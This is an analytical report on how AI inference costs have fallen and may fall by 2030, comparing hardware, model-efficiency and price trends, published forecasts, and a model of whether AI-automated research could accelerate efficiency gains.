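The 1.7× for hardware is the fall in average power, which depends on the model as well as the chip. Measured by energy, the hardware gain was 5.9×, because the newer chips also finished sooner. The gain from models was still 3.1×, for a total of 18×. The Quadro's datasheet dates from March 2019 and the M4 Max's specifications from 2024, so the hardware gain is spread over about five years. That is about 1.4× a year, in line with other estimates of hardware progress.

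Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one query at a time, as a laptop would. When they gave a data-centre chip 64 queries at once, it achieved 11 to 20 times as much success per joule as with one. Their trend is therefore weak evidence about busy servers, where hosts already use each fetch of the weights to serve many users.

Google's paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier.

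The figure covers the AI chips, the computers around them, idle machines and the data centre's overhead. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for about 42,000 such prompts.

Better chips can explain only a little of the 33×. Even if energy efficiency had improved as fast as computing per dollar, at 1.49× a year, a factor of 22 would remain unexplained. Google credits its software efforts, but the comparison doesn't hold the model or answer quality constant. If Google moved most users to a smaller model during the year, that would lower the median, just as running the old model more efficiently would. The median also doesn't show the energy used by the longest requests, which can be far more than a typical prompt uses.

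### Fewer parameters for the same score

Model size is another measure that doesn't depend on sellers' profit margins. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2.

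Researchers from Tsinghua University fitted a trend to 29 open base models, which have not been through the final stages of training. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) summarises the result as a doubling of the highest density about every 3.3 months. That is 12× a year, so a model could match last year's best score with a twelfth of the parameters.

The law does not hold for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how well 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, recalled facts. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. If density doubled every 3.5 months, as other research had found for reasoning, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. They gained 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have become much better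 at reasoning, but storing a fact seems to take as many parameters as it did in 2023.

The density measure is also very sensitive to small changes in score. On a test where ten times the parameters add 15 points, a model that gains 5 points because its developer trained it for the test appears more than twice as dense (10^(5/15) ≈ 2.2). The trend follows the densest models, which are the most likely to have been trained for the test.

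### How well do these results fit the price-based rate?

Price data suggest that algorithms make a given ability about 3× cheaper each year. That estimate rests on the GPQA and AIME tests, which depend heavily on reasoning, so the densing law suggests a fall closer to 12×. Longer answers could explain the difference, because a model with a twelfth of the parameters that writes four times as many tokens reduces arithmetic by only a factor of 3. Small models also save less in practice than their size suggests, as Patil's measurements of Qwen3-30B-A3B showed. For work that depends on recalling facts, the saving from smaller models should be well below 3×.

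Google's 33× gain and Nvidia's 2.77× gain in six months are far above the price-based rate, but each comes from one company's own systems, which started with room for large savings. The price data cover many hosts, including those with older chips and well-tuned software that have little left to gain. The public benchmarks don't cover the whole market either. *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google's own chips were missing from the April round of MLPerf.

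Together, the measurements make a rate of 3× a year plausible for reasoning tasks, but they don't confirm it. None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to take the cheapest model that reaches a given score each year, run each one in full batches on the same chip, and count every token it generates.

Savings from using smaller models don't count towards reductions in the cost of running a model of fixed size. The most useful evidence on this cost is the 9.7× gain in tokens per dollar from Hopper to Blackwell, because both systems were well tuned and ran at a speed that hosts sell. It shows that a gain of 2.1× a year was possible over three years for a large mixture-of-experts model. But part of that gain came from the one-off move to racks of 72 chips, and part probably came from the move to 4-bit numbers.

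## What do published forecasts say about 2030?

The most specific public forecast for 2030 implies slower progress than the 2.1× a year that Blackwell brought over Hopper. In March 2026, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted that running a one-trillion-parameter model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. It also expects models in 2030 to be up to 100 times as cost-efficient as the earliest models of similar size from 2022. Most other published figures cover computing power or the price of a given ability, so they aren't directly comparable with Gartner's forecast.

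### A trillion parameters for a tenth of the cost

A 90% fall over five years is a factor of 10, or 1.58× a year. This is a minimum because Gartner wrote "over 90%", and a 95% fall would be 1.82× a year. The comparison with 2022 implies a fall of at most 1.78× a year over eight years. If both figures are close to their stated limits, costs fell about 2.15× a year from 2022 to 2025 and will fall more slowly after that.

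Gartner modelled two sets of chip scenarios. In the "frontier" scenarios, the model runs on cutting-edge chips. In the "legacy blend" scenarios, it runs on a representative mix of available chips. Costs are considerably higher with the mix because older chips do less computing. The text of the press release doesn't specify which set the 90% reduction applies to. If the mix always lagged the newest chips by two years, and costs fell by a factor of 1.58 a year, the mix would cost 2.5 times as much in any given year, but its cost would fall at the same rate. A provider that ran the old mix in 2025 and only the newest chips in 2030 would cut its costs by a factor of 25.

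Will Sommer, the Gartner analyst behind the forecast, lists five drivers:

- more efficient semiconductors and infrastructure
- innovations in model design
- higher chip utilisation
- more use of chips specialised for inference
- the use of edge devices, such as phones and laptops, for some purposes

The press release doesn't show how much each driver contributes, so it's unclear how much of the fall comes from hardware. The drivers also overlap, since a chip specialised for inference is itself a more efficient semiconductor. The last driver, moving work to devices such as phones, fits the forecast badly. A trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes even in 4-bit form, far more than a phone can hold, so any work moved to a phone has to use a smaller model. That shifts part of the cost to the phone's owner and doesn't lower the cost of running the large model.

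Gartner also holds the total number of parameters constant, but the number of active parameters could still fall. If it halved by 2030 and costs fell proportionally, other improvements would need to cut costs only fivefold to reach the total reduction Gartner forecasts. The cost of running a model with a constant number of active parameters would then fall by a factor of just 1.38 a year.

The forecast is for what providers pay, and Gartner doesn't expect them to pass on all the savings. Sommer told CIO Dive that many of the largest labs are losing money and need lower costs relative to their revenue. He expects the cheapest AI to come from models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, either built into large technology companies' existing services or offered by open-source competitors.

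### Forecasts for computing power

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made projections to the end of 2027 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. He extended Epoch AI's historical trend for chip efficiency, 1.35× a year, and checked it against Nvidia's known and rumoured plans. He assumed that computing per dollar would grow roughly 1.4× a year, which would come to 5.4× if it lasted five years. He projected that the cost of owning computing power equivalent to one H100 would fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027, or about 1.3× a year.

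Dean's scenario also includes two much faster changes in 2027. The leading AI company gets its own inference chip, which has 720 terabytes per second of memory speed and costs $600,000, giving 13 times as much memory speed per dollar as he lists for the H100. Over the same year, the company's best model shrinks from the equivalent of 10 trillion dense parameters to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable. Both changes depend on AI systems doing much of the research and chip design, so they add little to the case that costs would fall similarly if that didn't happen.

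Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, includes both hardware and algorithms. It gives the cost of computing as

cost per unit of effective computing = 1 ÷ (H × S)

where H is the computing that a dollar of hardware provides and S is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its value. At the start of 2025, H grows 27.5% a year and S grows 70%, both compounded continuously. These are annual factors of 1.32× and 2.01×, or 2.65× together. Over five years, that would make effective computing about 130 times cheaper.

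In the model, however, improvements get harder to find. The equation for software is

growth rate of S = constant × S^(−0.32) × (research spending)^0.14

As S rises, its growth slows unless spending rises to compensate. To keep software improving at 70% a year, research spending would have to grow nearly fivefold every year. With constant spending, software would improve about 10-fold by 2030 instead of 33-fold. With hardware slowing under a similar equation, the total would be about 39-fold, or 2.1× a year. (This calculation leaves out the model's upper limits on efficiency, which would slow progress somewhat further.)

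*GATE* uses a single software factor for training and inference. Its default values draw largely on studies of training, whose rates don't carry over directly to serving, so even 2.1× a year isn't a forecast of serving costs.

### What energy outlooks assume

The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The agency works from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, rather than multiplying the number of AI requests by the energy each one uses, so the forecast doesn't show how energy per token will change.

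The IEA finds that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen 30% to 40% a year over the past decade. If that pace held for another five years, the energy needed for a fixed amount of computing would fall by a factor of 3.7 to 5.4. A smaller reduction is more likely because the IEA also finds that the gains are gradually slowing.

The IEA also finds that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, but it does not estimate how much energy an unchanged task will use in 2030. It expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple by then. If energy per task also kept falling tenfold a year, those data centres could do 300,000 times as many of the same tasks. The agency expects more demanding uses, such as video and agents, to absorb much of the efficiency gain.

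The International Energy Agency's (IEA) main projection for 2025 assumed efficiency gains similar to those of the previous five years, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*. The IEA also models a "High Efficiency Case", in which demand for AI is the same but companies use smaller models where they can, make models more efficient and run more of them on users' devices.

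### Adding up technologies

McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* (2026) works from the bottom up. The consultancy examined 13 technologies and estimated how much the most promising could reduce the cost per token:

| Technology | Estimated saving | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats and pruning | 85% to 95% | 6.7× to 20× |
| Stacking memory and processor in one package | 80% to 90% | 5× to 10× |
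| Chips designed for inference | 70% to 80% | 3.3× to 5× |

Multiplying these savings together gives a total of between 110× and 1,000×. McKinsey's own total is lower, at "up to two orders of magnitude", or 100×, probably because the savings overlap. Shorter numbers and stacked memory both relieve the same bottleneck, the time spent fetching data, so a provider that has adopted one gains less from the other.

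McKinsey gives neither a starting year nor a date for the 100×, only "over time". Providers that already serve models in 4 bits have already made part of the largest saving. The saving from stacking depends on joining chips directly, copper to copper, which manufacturers still struggle to do reliably in tall stacks of memory. Most of the industry expects large-scale use of this method only in HBM5 memory or a later generation.

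McKinsey expects all improvements within today's silicon technology to bring a combined gain of 10 to 100 times, with diminishing returns. The lower end would match Gartner's tenfold fall if it arrived in five years, but McKinsey gives no date, so its estimate is only weak support for Gartner's forecast.

### Forecasts for a given ability

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a far faster fall in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, where he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". He presented this as an observation and discussed what would follow if it continued, but he didn't name an end date. If the trend held from 2025 to 2030, a given level of AI would become 100,000 times cheaper to use.

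Altman's only example is the fall in the price per token from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024, which he put at about 150×. But in Cottier and colleagues' data, the price fell only fivefold, from $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $7.50 for GPT-4o. He probably meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024. It was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output.

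Altman went further in July 2025, saying that the cost of each "unit of intelligence" had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years, as quoted in Lichtenberg (2025), *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*. That would be a total fall of more than 100,000×. The price of GPT-3's ability would have had to fall from $60 per million tokens to below $0.0006. Only eight months earlier, Appenzeller had found that the cheapest model with that ability cost $0.06, so the claim can't be right for GPT-3's ability, although Altman may have had newer abilities in mind.

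Appenzeller arrived at the same tenfold rate in November 2024 but was more cautious about the future, warning that the decline might slow. He named six causes: better chips, shorter number formats, better software, smaller models, better training after the initial stage, and thinner margins as hosts competed to serve open models. He expected some of these to continue but was less sure about others, particularly shorter formats.

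Epoch AI expects buyers to pay more for access to the most capable models if demand for tokens keeps growing about tenfold a year, because demand is then likely to outgrow the supply of computing power. This doesn't contradict Altman, since the most capable model is a different one each year.

### The forecasts side by side

The rates below range from 1.3× to 10× a year, and what the forecaster holds fixed explains much of the difference.

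| Source | What is held fixed | Forecast or implied change | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Amount of computing, measured in energy | Past trend, slowing | 1.3× to 1.4× at most |
| Dean | Amount of computing, measured in dollars | To 2027 | about 1.4× |
| *GATE* | Amount of computing, adjusted for better algorithms | From 2025, slowing unless research spending soars | 2.65× at the start |
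| Gartner | Total parameters | Over 10× from 2025 to 2030 | at least 1.58× |
| McKinsey | One token, with small losses of quality allowed | Up to 100×, undated | none given |
| *Three Observations* | Level of ability | Continuing trend, no end date | about 10× |
| Epoch AI | Access to the most capable models | Price rises if computing runs short | none given |

Gartner's rate is only a little above Dean's for chips alone. Either Gartner expects little improvement from model design and software, or its forecast is deliberately cautious, as the phrase "over 90%" suggests. The gap between Gartner and Altman is much larger, but Altman's rate is for a given ability, which can move to a smaller model every year, while Gartner's is for a model that always has a trillion parameters.

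### How have the forecasts done so far?

Altman's rule has had the clearest test. It predicts a 32-fold fall in cost from January 2025 to July 2026. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell about 145-fold over that period, even at GPT-5.6 Luna's launch price. Roodman's average of 13× a year is also slightly above the rule, but Roodman's 4.7× a year for two-year-old abilities and Zhu's 1.7× are well below it.

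A later comparison is consistent with the GPQA result. GPT-5.2 launched in December 2025 at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*. Less than eight months later, at the end of July, Luna's prices were $0.20 and $1.20, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). That is about 9 times lower for input and 12 times lower for output. Luna had the same Intelligence Index score as GPT-5.4, a newer flagship than GPT-5.2, so it is probably at least as capable as GPT-5.2 on the tests in that index. However, the two models may use different numbers of tokens per task, and most of the fall came from a single price cut during a price war. The rule has worked well for new abilities over a year and a half, but that is still poor evidence that it will hold until 2030.

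Dean's cost projections were slightly too cautious in their first year. He projected that the cost of a given amount of computing would fall by a factor of 1.6 between 2024 and 2025. In Epoch AI's sales data, computing per dollar roughly doubled each year from mid-2024, although those data cover only the chips and Dean's figure includes the data centre.

Epoch AI's warning about the most capable models has not come true in list prices. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper flagships in September 2026, even though chip rents had risen. Epoch AI's forecast depends on a shortage severe enough for sellers to raise prices, and competition between the two companies may have delayed price increases.

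Gartner's forecast for 2030 can't be tested yet, but its figures also imply that costs fell at most tenfold between 2022 and 2025. SemiAnalysis measured a 9.7-fold gain in tokens per dollar for DeepSeek-R1 just from replacing Hopper chips with Blackwell racks. In 2022 most providers were still using chips older than Hopper, and their serving software was much less efficient. Gartner has therefore probably understated past progress for large mixture-of-experts models on the newest chips, though its figure may be about right for providers that still run many older chips.

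## What do the measured rates imply for 2030?

The simplest way to project a measured rate to 2030 is to assume it holds for five years and raise it to the fifth power. The results are scenarios, not predictions, because nobody knows whether any of these rates will last. Compounding also magnifies the differences between estimates. Something that gets 1.3 times cheaper each year is 3.7 times cheaper after five years, while something that gets 3 times cheaper each year is 243 times cheaper.

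### A model of fixed size

Rahman estimates that hardware improves by 1.3× a year, which would cut the cost of running a model of fixed size by a factor of 1.3^5 = 3.7 over five years. For the cost to fall tenfold, as Gartner forecasts, software would have to contribute the remaining factor of 10 ÷ 3.7 = 2.7, or only 1.22× a year.

That looks achievable. DeepSeek's service in early 2025 ran at about 20% utilisation. If the whole 2.7× had to come from keeping the chips busier, utilisation would have to reach 54%, which is a lot for a service that must answer quickly. If DeepSeek also halved the length of its numbers, on chips that do twice as much arithmetic in the shorter format, 27% would be enough. (If the 1.3× already includes the extra speed of shorter formats, this counts part of the saving twice.)

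| Scenario for a fixed model, 2025 to 2030 | Hardware | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rents stay flat, software improves 1.22× a year | 1× | 2.7× | 2.7× |
| Hardware at 1.3× a year, no better software | 3.7× | 1× | 3.7× |
| Hardware at 1.3×, software at 1.22× | 3.7× | 2.7× | 10× |
| Hardware at 1.49×, software at 1.22× | 7.3× | 2.7× | 20× |

The forecast depends as much on a provider's starting hardware as on the rates. A provider that served a large mixture-of-experts model on Hopper chips in 2025 could cut its cost per token almost tenfold by moving to Blackwell racks, which SemiAnalysis measured at 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar. Four more years of hardware progress at 1.3× a year would bring the total to about 28×. A provider that already had Blackwell racks in 2025 would not get the initial 9.7× gain. Repeating the Hopper-to-Blackwell pace of 2.1× a year for all five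 years would give 41×, but that would require another change as large as the move from groups of eight chips to groups of 72.

### A fixed level of ability

The rates for a fixed ability are faster and vary much more. Zhu's rate of 1.67× a year is at the slow end. Zhu also cites an OECD index that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4× a year, although that index covers more kinds of AI than text and code.

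| Measured rate | Annual reduction factor | If it held for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, all models on sale | 1.67× | 13× |
| OECD index | 2.4× | 80× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value open-weight models on GPQA | 4.6× | about 2,000× |
| Epoch AI's rough range | 5× to 10× | 3,000× to 100,000× |
| Roodman, average over five benchmarks | 13× | 370,000× |

The open-weight rate is the most useful of these rates for estimating technical progress, because changes in sellers' margins affect it least. But its 90% interval runs from 2.2× to 9.6× a year, which compounds over five years to between about 50× and more than 80,000×. The interval accounts for statistical error in a 19-month trend but not for the chance that the trend changes.

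Roodman's 13× should not be extrapolated for a single level of ability, even if the average stays at 13× until 2030. It is an average over scores first reached at different times, and newly reached scores keep joining it, so the average can hold steady even as the rate for each score slows.

Applying a 370,000× fall to real prices shows the problem. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. By January 2030 the same score would cost $0.0000008 a question, which buys about two-thirds of one output token at GPT-5.6 Luna's reduced price.

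Cheaper computing would help, but not enough. At $2 an hour and 30% utilisation, the chip from the first worked example does 5.4 × 10^17 useful FLOP per dollar. If a dollar buys ten times as much by 2030, $0.0000008 will pay for about 4.4 × 10^12 FLOP. That is enough for a model with 4.4 billion active parameters to process 500 tokens, including the question, reasoning and answer, if the seller makes no profit. DeepSeek distilled R1 into models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which scored 34% and 49% on GPQA with room to reason for far longer than 500 tokens. The test also requires a lot of factual knowledge, which small models have hardly got better at storing.

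The rate also depends on how high the score is. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA score, the lowest price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top band and 1.7 a year in the bottom band. Over five years, those rates would cut the price by factors of 29 million and 14. The first is implausible, but a 14-fold drop is believable for an ability that the smallest models on sale already have.

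### A rate that slows with age

Roodman and Bye give two points from which to draw a more realistic curve. The cost of reaching a score falls 75× a year when the score is new and 4.7× a year when it is two years old. In natural logarithms, the yearly rate drops from 4.32 to 1.54, so it loses about 40% of its value each year. If it goes on losing 40% a year, an ability that was new at the start of 2025 gets cheaper as follows:

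| Age of the ability | Annual rate at that age | Total fall so far |
|---|---|---|
| New | 75× | none |
| 1 year | 13× | 29× |
| 2 years | 4.7× | 220× |
| 3 years | 2.5× | 730× |
| 4 years | 1.7× | 1,500× |
| 5 years | 1.4× | 2,300× |

The total is about 2,300×, less than a hundredth of the 370,000×. Only the first three rates in the table are based on data, and the later ones are assumptions. The final rate is sensible, though. After five years, the price would be falling 1.4× a year, barely faster than hardware alone would lower it, as one would expect once the smallest useful model has the ability.

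A more optimistic version keeps the rate at 4.7× a year from the second year onwards. The total is then 220 × 4.7^3, or about 23,000×.

For an ability that was already two years old in 2025, most of the rapid fall in price is over. If the price kept falling by 4.7× a year, the ability would still be 2,300 times cheaper by 2030. If the rate keeps slowing until it reaches the hardware rate of 1.3× a year and then stays there, the total fall is only 18×. Zhu's data support the lower figure. The price of the cheapest model above the median ability of January 2025 fell by 1.6× a year, which comes to about 10× over five years.

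So far, the cost in the GPQA example has fallen faster than the slowing curve predicts. The curve gives a fall of about 90× in the first 18 months, but the actual fall was 145× at Luna's launch price and 725× after the price cut. If the reduced price lasts, the cost has to fall only another 3.2× by January 2030 to complete the 2,300× fall. Either the curve predicts too slow a fall for this ability, or a price war brought forward savings that would otherwise have come later.

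A smooth curve will not predict the timing of cost declines correctly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), a news article on Roodman's study, reports that the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath barely changed from 2025 until mid-2026 and then dropped sharply. Anyone who fitted a trend in spring 2026 would have concluded that progress had stopped.

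The slowing matters a lot to anyone planning around a task that AI can only just do. Epoch AI imagines an AI system that can initially rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. With prices falling tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If that pace continued for five years, the cost would fall to 50 cents. On the slowing curve, it would fall to about $22, which is 43 times as much but still trivial next to a programmer's wage.

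### Tenfold and a thousandfold at once

Forecasts that AI will be ten times cheaper by 2030 and that it will be a thousand times cheaper can both be right, because the first usually refers to the cost of running the same model and the second to the cost of reaching the same level of ability with any model. The table uses the earlier example of a model with 40 billion active parameters that needs 10,000 tokens for a task, and assumes that the cost of running any given model falls tenfold.

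| | 2025 | Same model in 2030 | Smaller model with the same ability in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 40 billion | 40 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.0012 |
| Tokens for the task | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of serving the task | $0.0015 | $0.00015 | $0.0000024 |
| Seller's margin | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Price of the task | $0.003 | $0.0003 | $0.000003 |

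A user who stays with the old model pays a tenth of the 2025 price, and one who switches to a newer model pays a thousandth. The newer model is another 100 times cheaper because it has 12.5 times fewer active parameters, writes 5 times fewer tokens and is sold at a price 1.6 times closer to cost. A thousandfold fall over five years is 4.0× a year, slightly slower than the 4.6× a year measured for open-weight models.

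The numbers in the last column are invented, and the small model might fail on tasks that need broad knowledge. But a change of model can matter more than years of better hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Jason Li that the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million AI agents at once on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 30 to 60 times as many. DeepSeek's model is less capable, so the difference becomes a saving only on tasks that the cheaper model gets good enough to do.

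### One pooled estimate and its range

Each scenario so far rests on one or two studies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the computing needed for a fixed task. The estimates are in log points, the natural logarithm of the annual reduction factor, so five years of progress at a constant rate is five times one year's.

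| What got cheaper | Log points a year | Annual factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPQA score from open-weight models, after removing hardware progress | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Training to a fixed error in predicting text | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training to a fixed accuracy on images | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that don't grow with scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 |

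The weighted average of the measured rates is 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5×, with a 95% range from 0.42 to 2.02 log points. Over five years, that rate compounds to e^(5 × 0.92), or about 100×, with a range from 8× to more than 20,000×.

These figures leave out hardware progress. Multiplying them by 3.7 for five years of better chips gives a central estimate of about a 370× reduction in the cost of a fixed level of ability, with a range from 30× to 90,000×. The central estimate is well below the 2,000× from the open-weight trend, mainly because the three training studies lower the average.

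The training estimates probably pull the pooled figure down too far. Savings in training don't carry over directly to serving, so they are weak evidence about serving costs in either direction. The lowest of the four estimates is the hardest to justify. It excludes gains that grow with the size of the training run, which makes sense if computing power is fixed, as it is in Tadepalli's model, but training runs will keep growing until 2030. With those gains included, the same research implies about 2.1× a year instead of 1.1×, and the pooled five-year figure rises from 100× to 170×. Tadepalli also uses the hardware adjustment from *The Price of Progress*, which removes slightly too much. Correcting only that adjustment would raise the pooled figure from 100× to about 125×.

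The range is too narrow because its width averages the uncertainty within each study and leaves out the disagreement between them. One of the four estimates, 0.09, lies far outside it. If that rate were right for serving, five years of algorithmic progress would cut the cost of a task by a factor of only 1.6.

### What could slow the fall

Better serving software can't make models 100× cheaper to run by itself, because even perfect utilisation and one-bit numbers would together reduce the cost by a factor of at most 13 to 20. The remaining factor of at least 5 would have to come from reducing the chips' workload through smaller models, shorter answers or more compact caches.

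Epoch AI suspects that models have a minimum useful size, which shrinking models will at some point reach. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that benchmarks overstate their abilities. If so, people using models for real work never got part of the measured gain of 5× to 10× a year. The size limit may already be close for recalling facts, but it could be a long way off for narrow reasoning tasks, which need less stored knowledge.

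A chip shortage would slow the fall in customers' prices more than it would slow technical progress. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If renting the same computing power costs as much in 2030 as it did in 2025, chip makers and cloud companies would keep the entire 3.7× gain from better chips. For customers, the 2,000× scenario for open-weight models would shrink to about 550×, and the tenfold scenario for a fixed model would shrink to 2.7×.

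Shrinking margins can't keep lowering prices for long. Hosts of open-weight models seemed to charge less than twice what they paid for chips, so competition could at most halve those prices. A seller with an 85% margin can cut its price only 6.7-fold before it sells at cost. At 75× a year, prices would fall that far in less than six months. Prices might also rise. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that AI companies are selling at a loss with investors' money, so some of the fall in prices is a subsidy. That part would be reversed if investors stopped covering the losses.

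Model size seems the most serious of these four limits for the thousandfold scenarios, because those scenarios depend on replacing large models with small ones. The supply of chips matters most for a model of fixed size.

### What could speed it up

A new design could break any of these trends, as the transformer did in training and DeepSeek's compressed cache did for long contexts. Extrapolating from earlier data would not have predicted either change, and it would not predict the next one. This is a reason to distrust the upper limits in these scenarios as well as the rates.

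AI systems doing the research themselves are a more predictable source of faster progress, since they have already started. GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI make serving improvements of about 1.44×. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than a third of the 2.7× that software has to contribute to a tenfold fall by 2030. But the model was helping with well-defined engineering problems whose results are easy to measure. Stewart reports that frontier models can't yet automate AI research and development, which Epoch AI's new benchmark InnovationEval is designed to test.

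The staff of leading AI companies has grown by about 2.4× a year since late 2022, or 0.86 log points. Tadepalli divides the annual growth in efficiency, 0.92 log points, by this rate and finds that efficiency has doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of research input. If that ratio holds, efficiency will improve faster when research input grows faster, whether the input comes from people or from AI.

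| Annual growth in research input | Annual growth in efficiency | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.6× | 10× |
| 2.4×, as since 2022 | 2.5× | 100× |
| 3.6× | 4.0× | 1,000× |

The ratio holds only once both are growing steadily. A change in hiring today would therefore take time to have its full effect, and the real totals would be closer to 100×. The table still shows that all the trend lines assume the research workforce will keep more than doubling every year, as it did in the past. Another five years of that growth would make the workforce 74 times as large, which no company can manage by hiring people. Unless AI does a growing share of the work, the rate of 2.5× a year will probably fall.

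### Could the research accelerate itself?

If AI can do enough of AI research, the same chips can run more AI researchers as AI gets cheaper, and those researchers then make AI cheaper still. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, asks when this loop would speed up by itself, with no growth in chips or human staff. In the model, efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

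Efficiency gains and capability gains can't substitute for each other. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people, however cheap the other tasks become. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computing is spread over more tasks, so each gets less. Efficiency gains have an effect similar to increasing the number of automated researchers.

Each condition compares a rate of progress with the growth in research input that produced it:

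efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ research growth = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (k × s × h) ÷ ((1 − σ) × research growth) = 3.45

In the second line, h is the growth in the length of task that AI can complete half the time. The evaluation group METR finds that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The share of that growth due to software rather than more training compute is s, which is 46%. The parameter k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. Its value of 1.31 implies that each doubling in task length automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The parameter σ measures how easily one research task can replace another.

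The loop accelerates if both returns are above 1. Both are in the central estimates, though the return for efficiency is only just above 1. Tadepalli also drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the ranges reflect a choice of studies and the data come from past AI development.

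The firmer result is that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest known source of uncertainty in this model. This is the rate at which a fixed ability gets cheaper to run, after removing the effects of hardware and margins. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The loop accelerated in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

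That ranking has the same weaknesses as the pooled estimate. The four studies disagree enough to justify a wider range for efficiency, which would probably make efficiency matter even more. The two growth rates in the efficiency ratio also come from different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025. Because the ratio is only 1.07, a small error in either rate could change whether it is above or below 1.

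The model counts only the computing needed to run AI researchers. It leaves out the computing they would need for experiments, which could hold back progress even if both conditions were met. It also assumes people always do some of the tasks, so it can't show what happens once AI does all of the research.

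## Why can spending rise while a given ability gets cheaper?

An AI bill is the number of tasks, times the tokens used per task, times the price per token. Users can cancel out a fall in price by choosing a stronger model with more expensive tokens, letting it reason for longer, or giving it more tasks. If the price per token halves while a company triples the tokens per task and doubles the number of tasks, its bill triples.

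### The best result costs more each year

Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running the record-holding model on each of three benchmarks in 2024 and 2025. That cost rose 3× to 18× a year, while the price of a fixed score fell. This can happen if, for example, inference gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference. The new best result then costs 10 times as much as the old one.

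The range is based on very few models, since only seven set a record on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Even across all models, not just the record-setters, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose.

Sellers sometimes raise list prices too. According to Willison, Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and scheduled both models to double in price on 1 December 2026.

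### Progress on a fixed budget

If some of the improvement in scores comes from spending more, a buyer with a fixed budget sees slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much slower by fitting two equations to the models on the price-performance frontier:

logit(score) = constant + b × years

logit(score) = constant + c × years + d × log(cost of running the benchmark)

The logit is again the log-odds of a correct answer. In the first equation, b is the yearly gain without adjusting for what the models cost to run. In the second, c is the yearly gain among models that cost the same to run.

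| Benchmark | Yearly gain in log-odds | Yearly gain at constant cost | Share of the gain that goes with higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

On GPQA, a gain of 1.30 in log-odds over a year would take a model from 50% to 79%, while a gain of 0.68 would take it only to 66%. The fitted value of d is 0.57, so spending ten times as much adds about 1.3 to the log-odds, nearly as much as two years of progress at constant cost.

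Cost here is measured in dollars, and a dollar buys more computing each year, so progress with a constant amount of computing would be even slower. The coding result is also too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, because the estimate of 1.10 has a standard error of 0.57.

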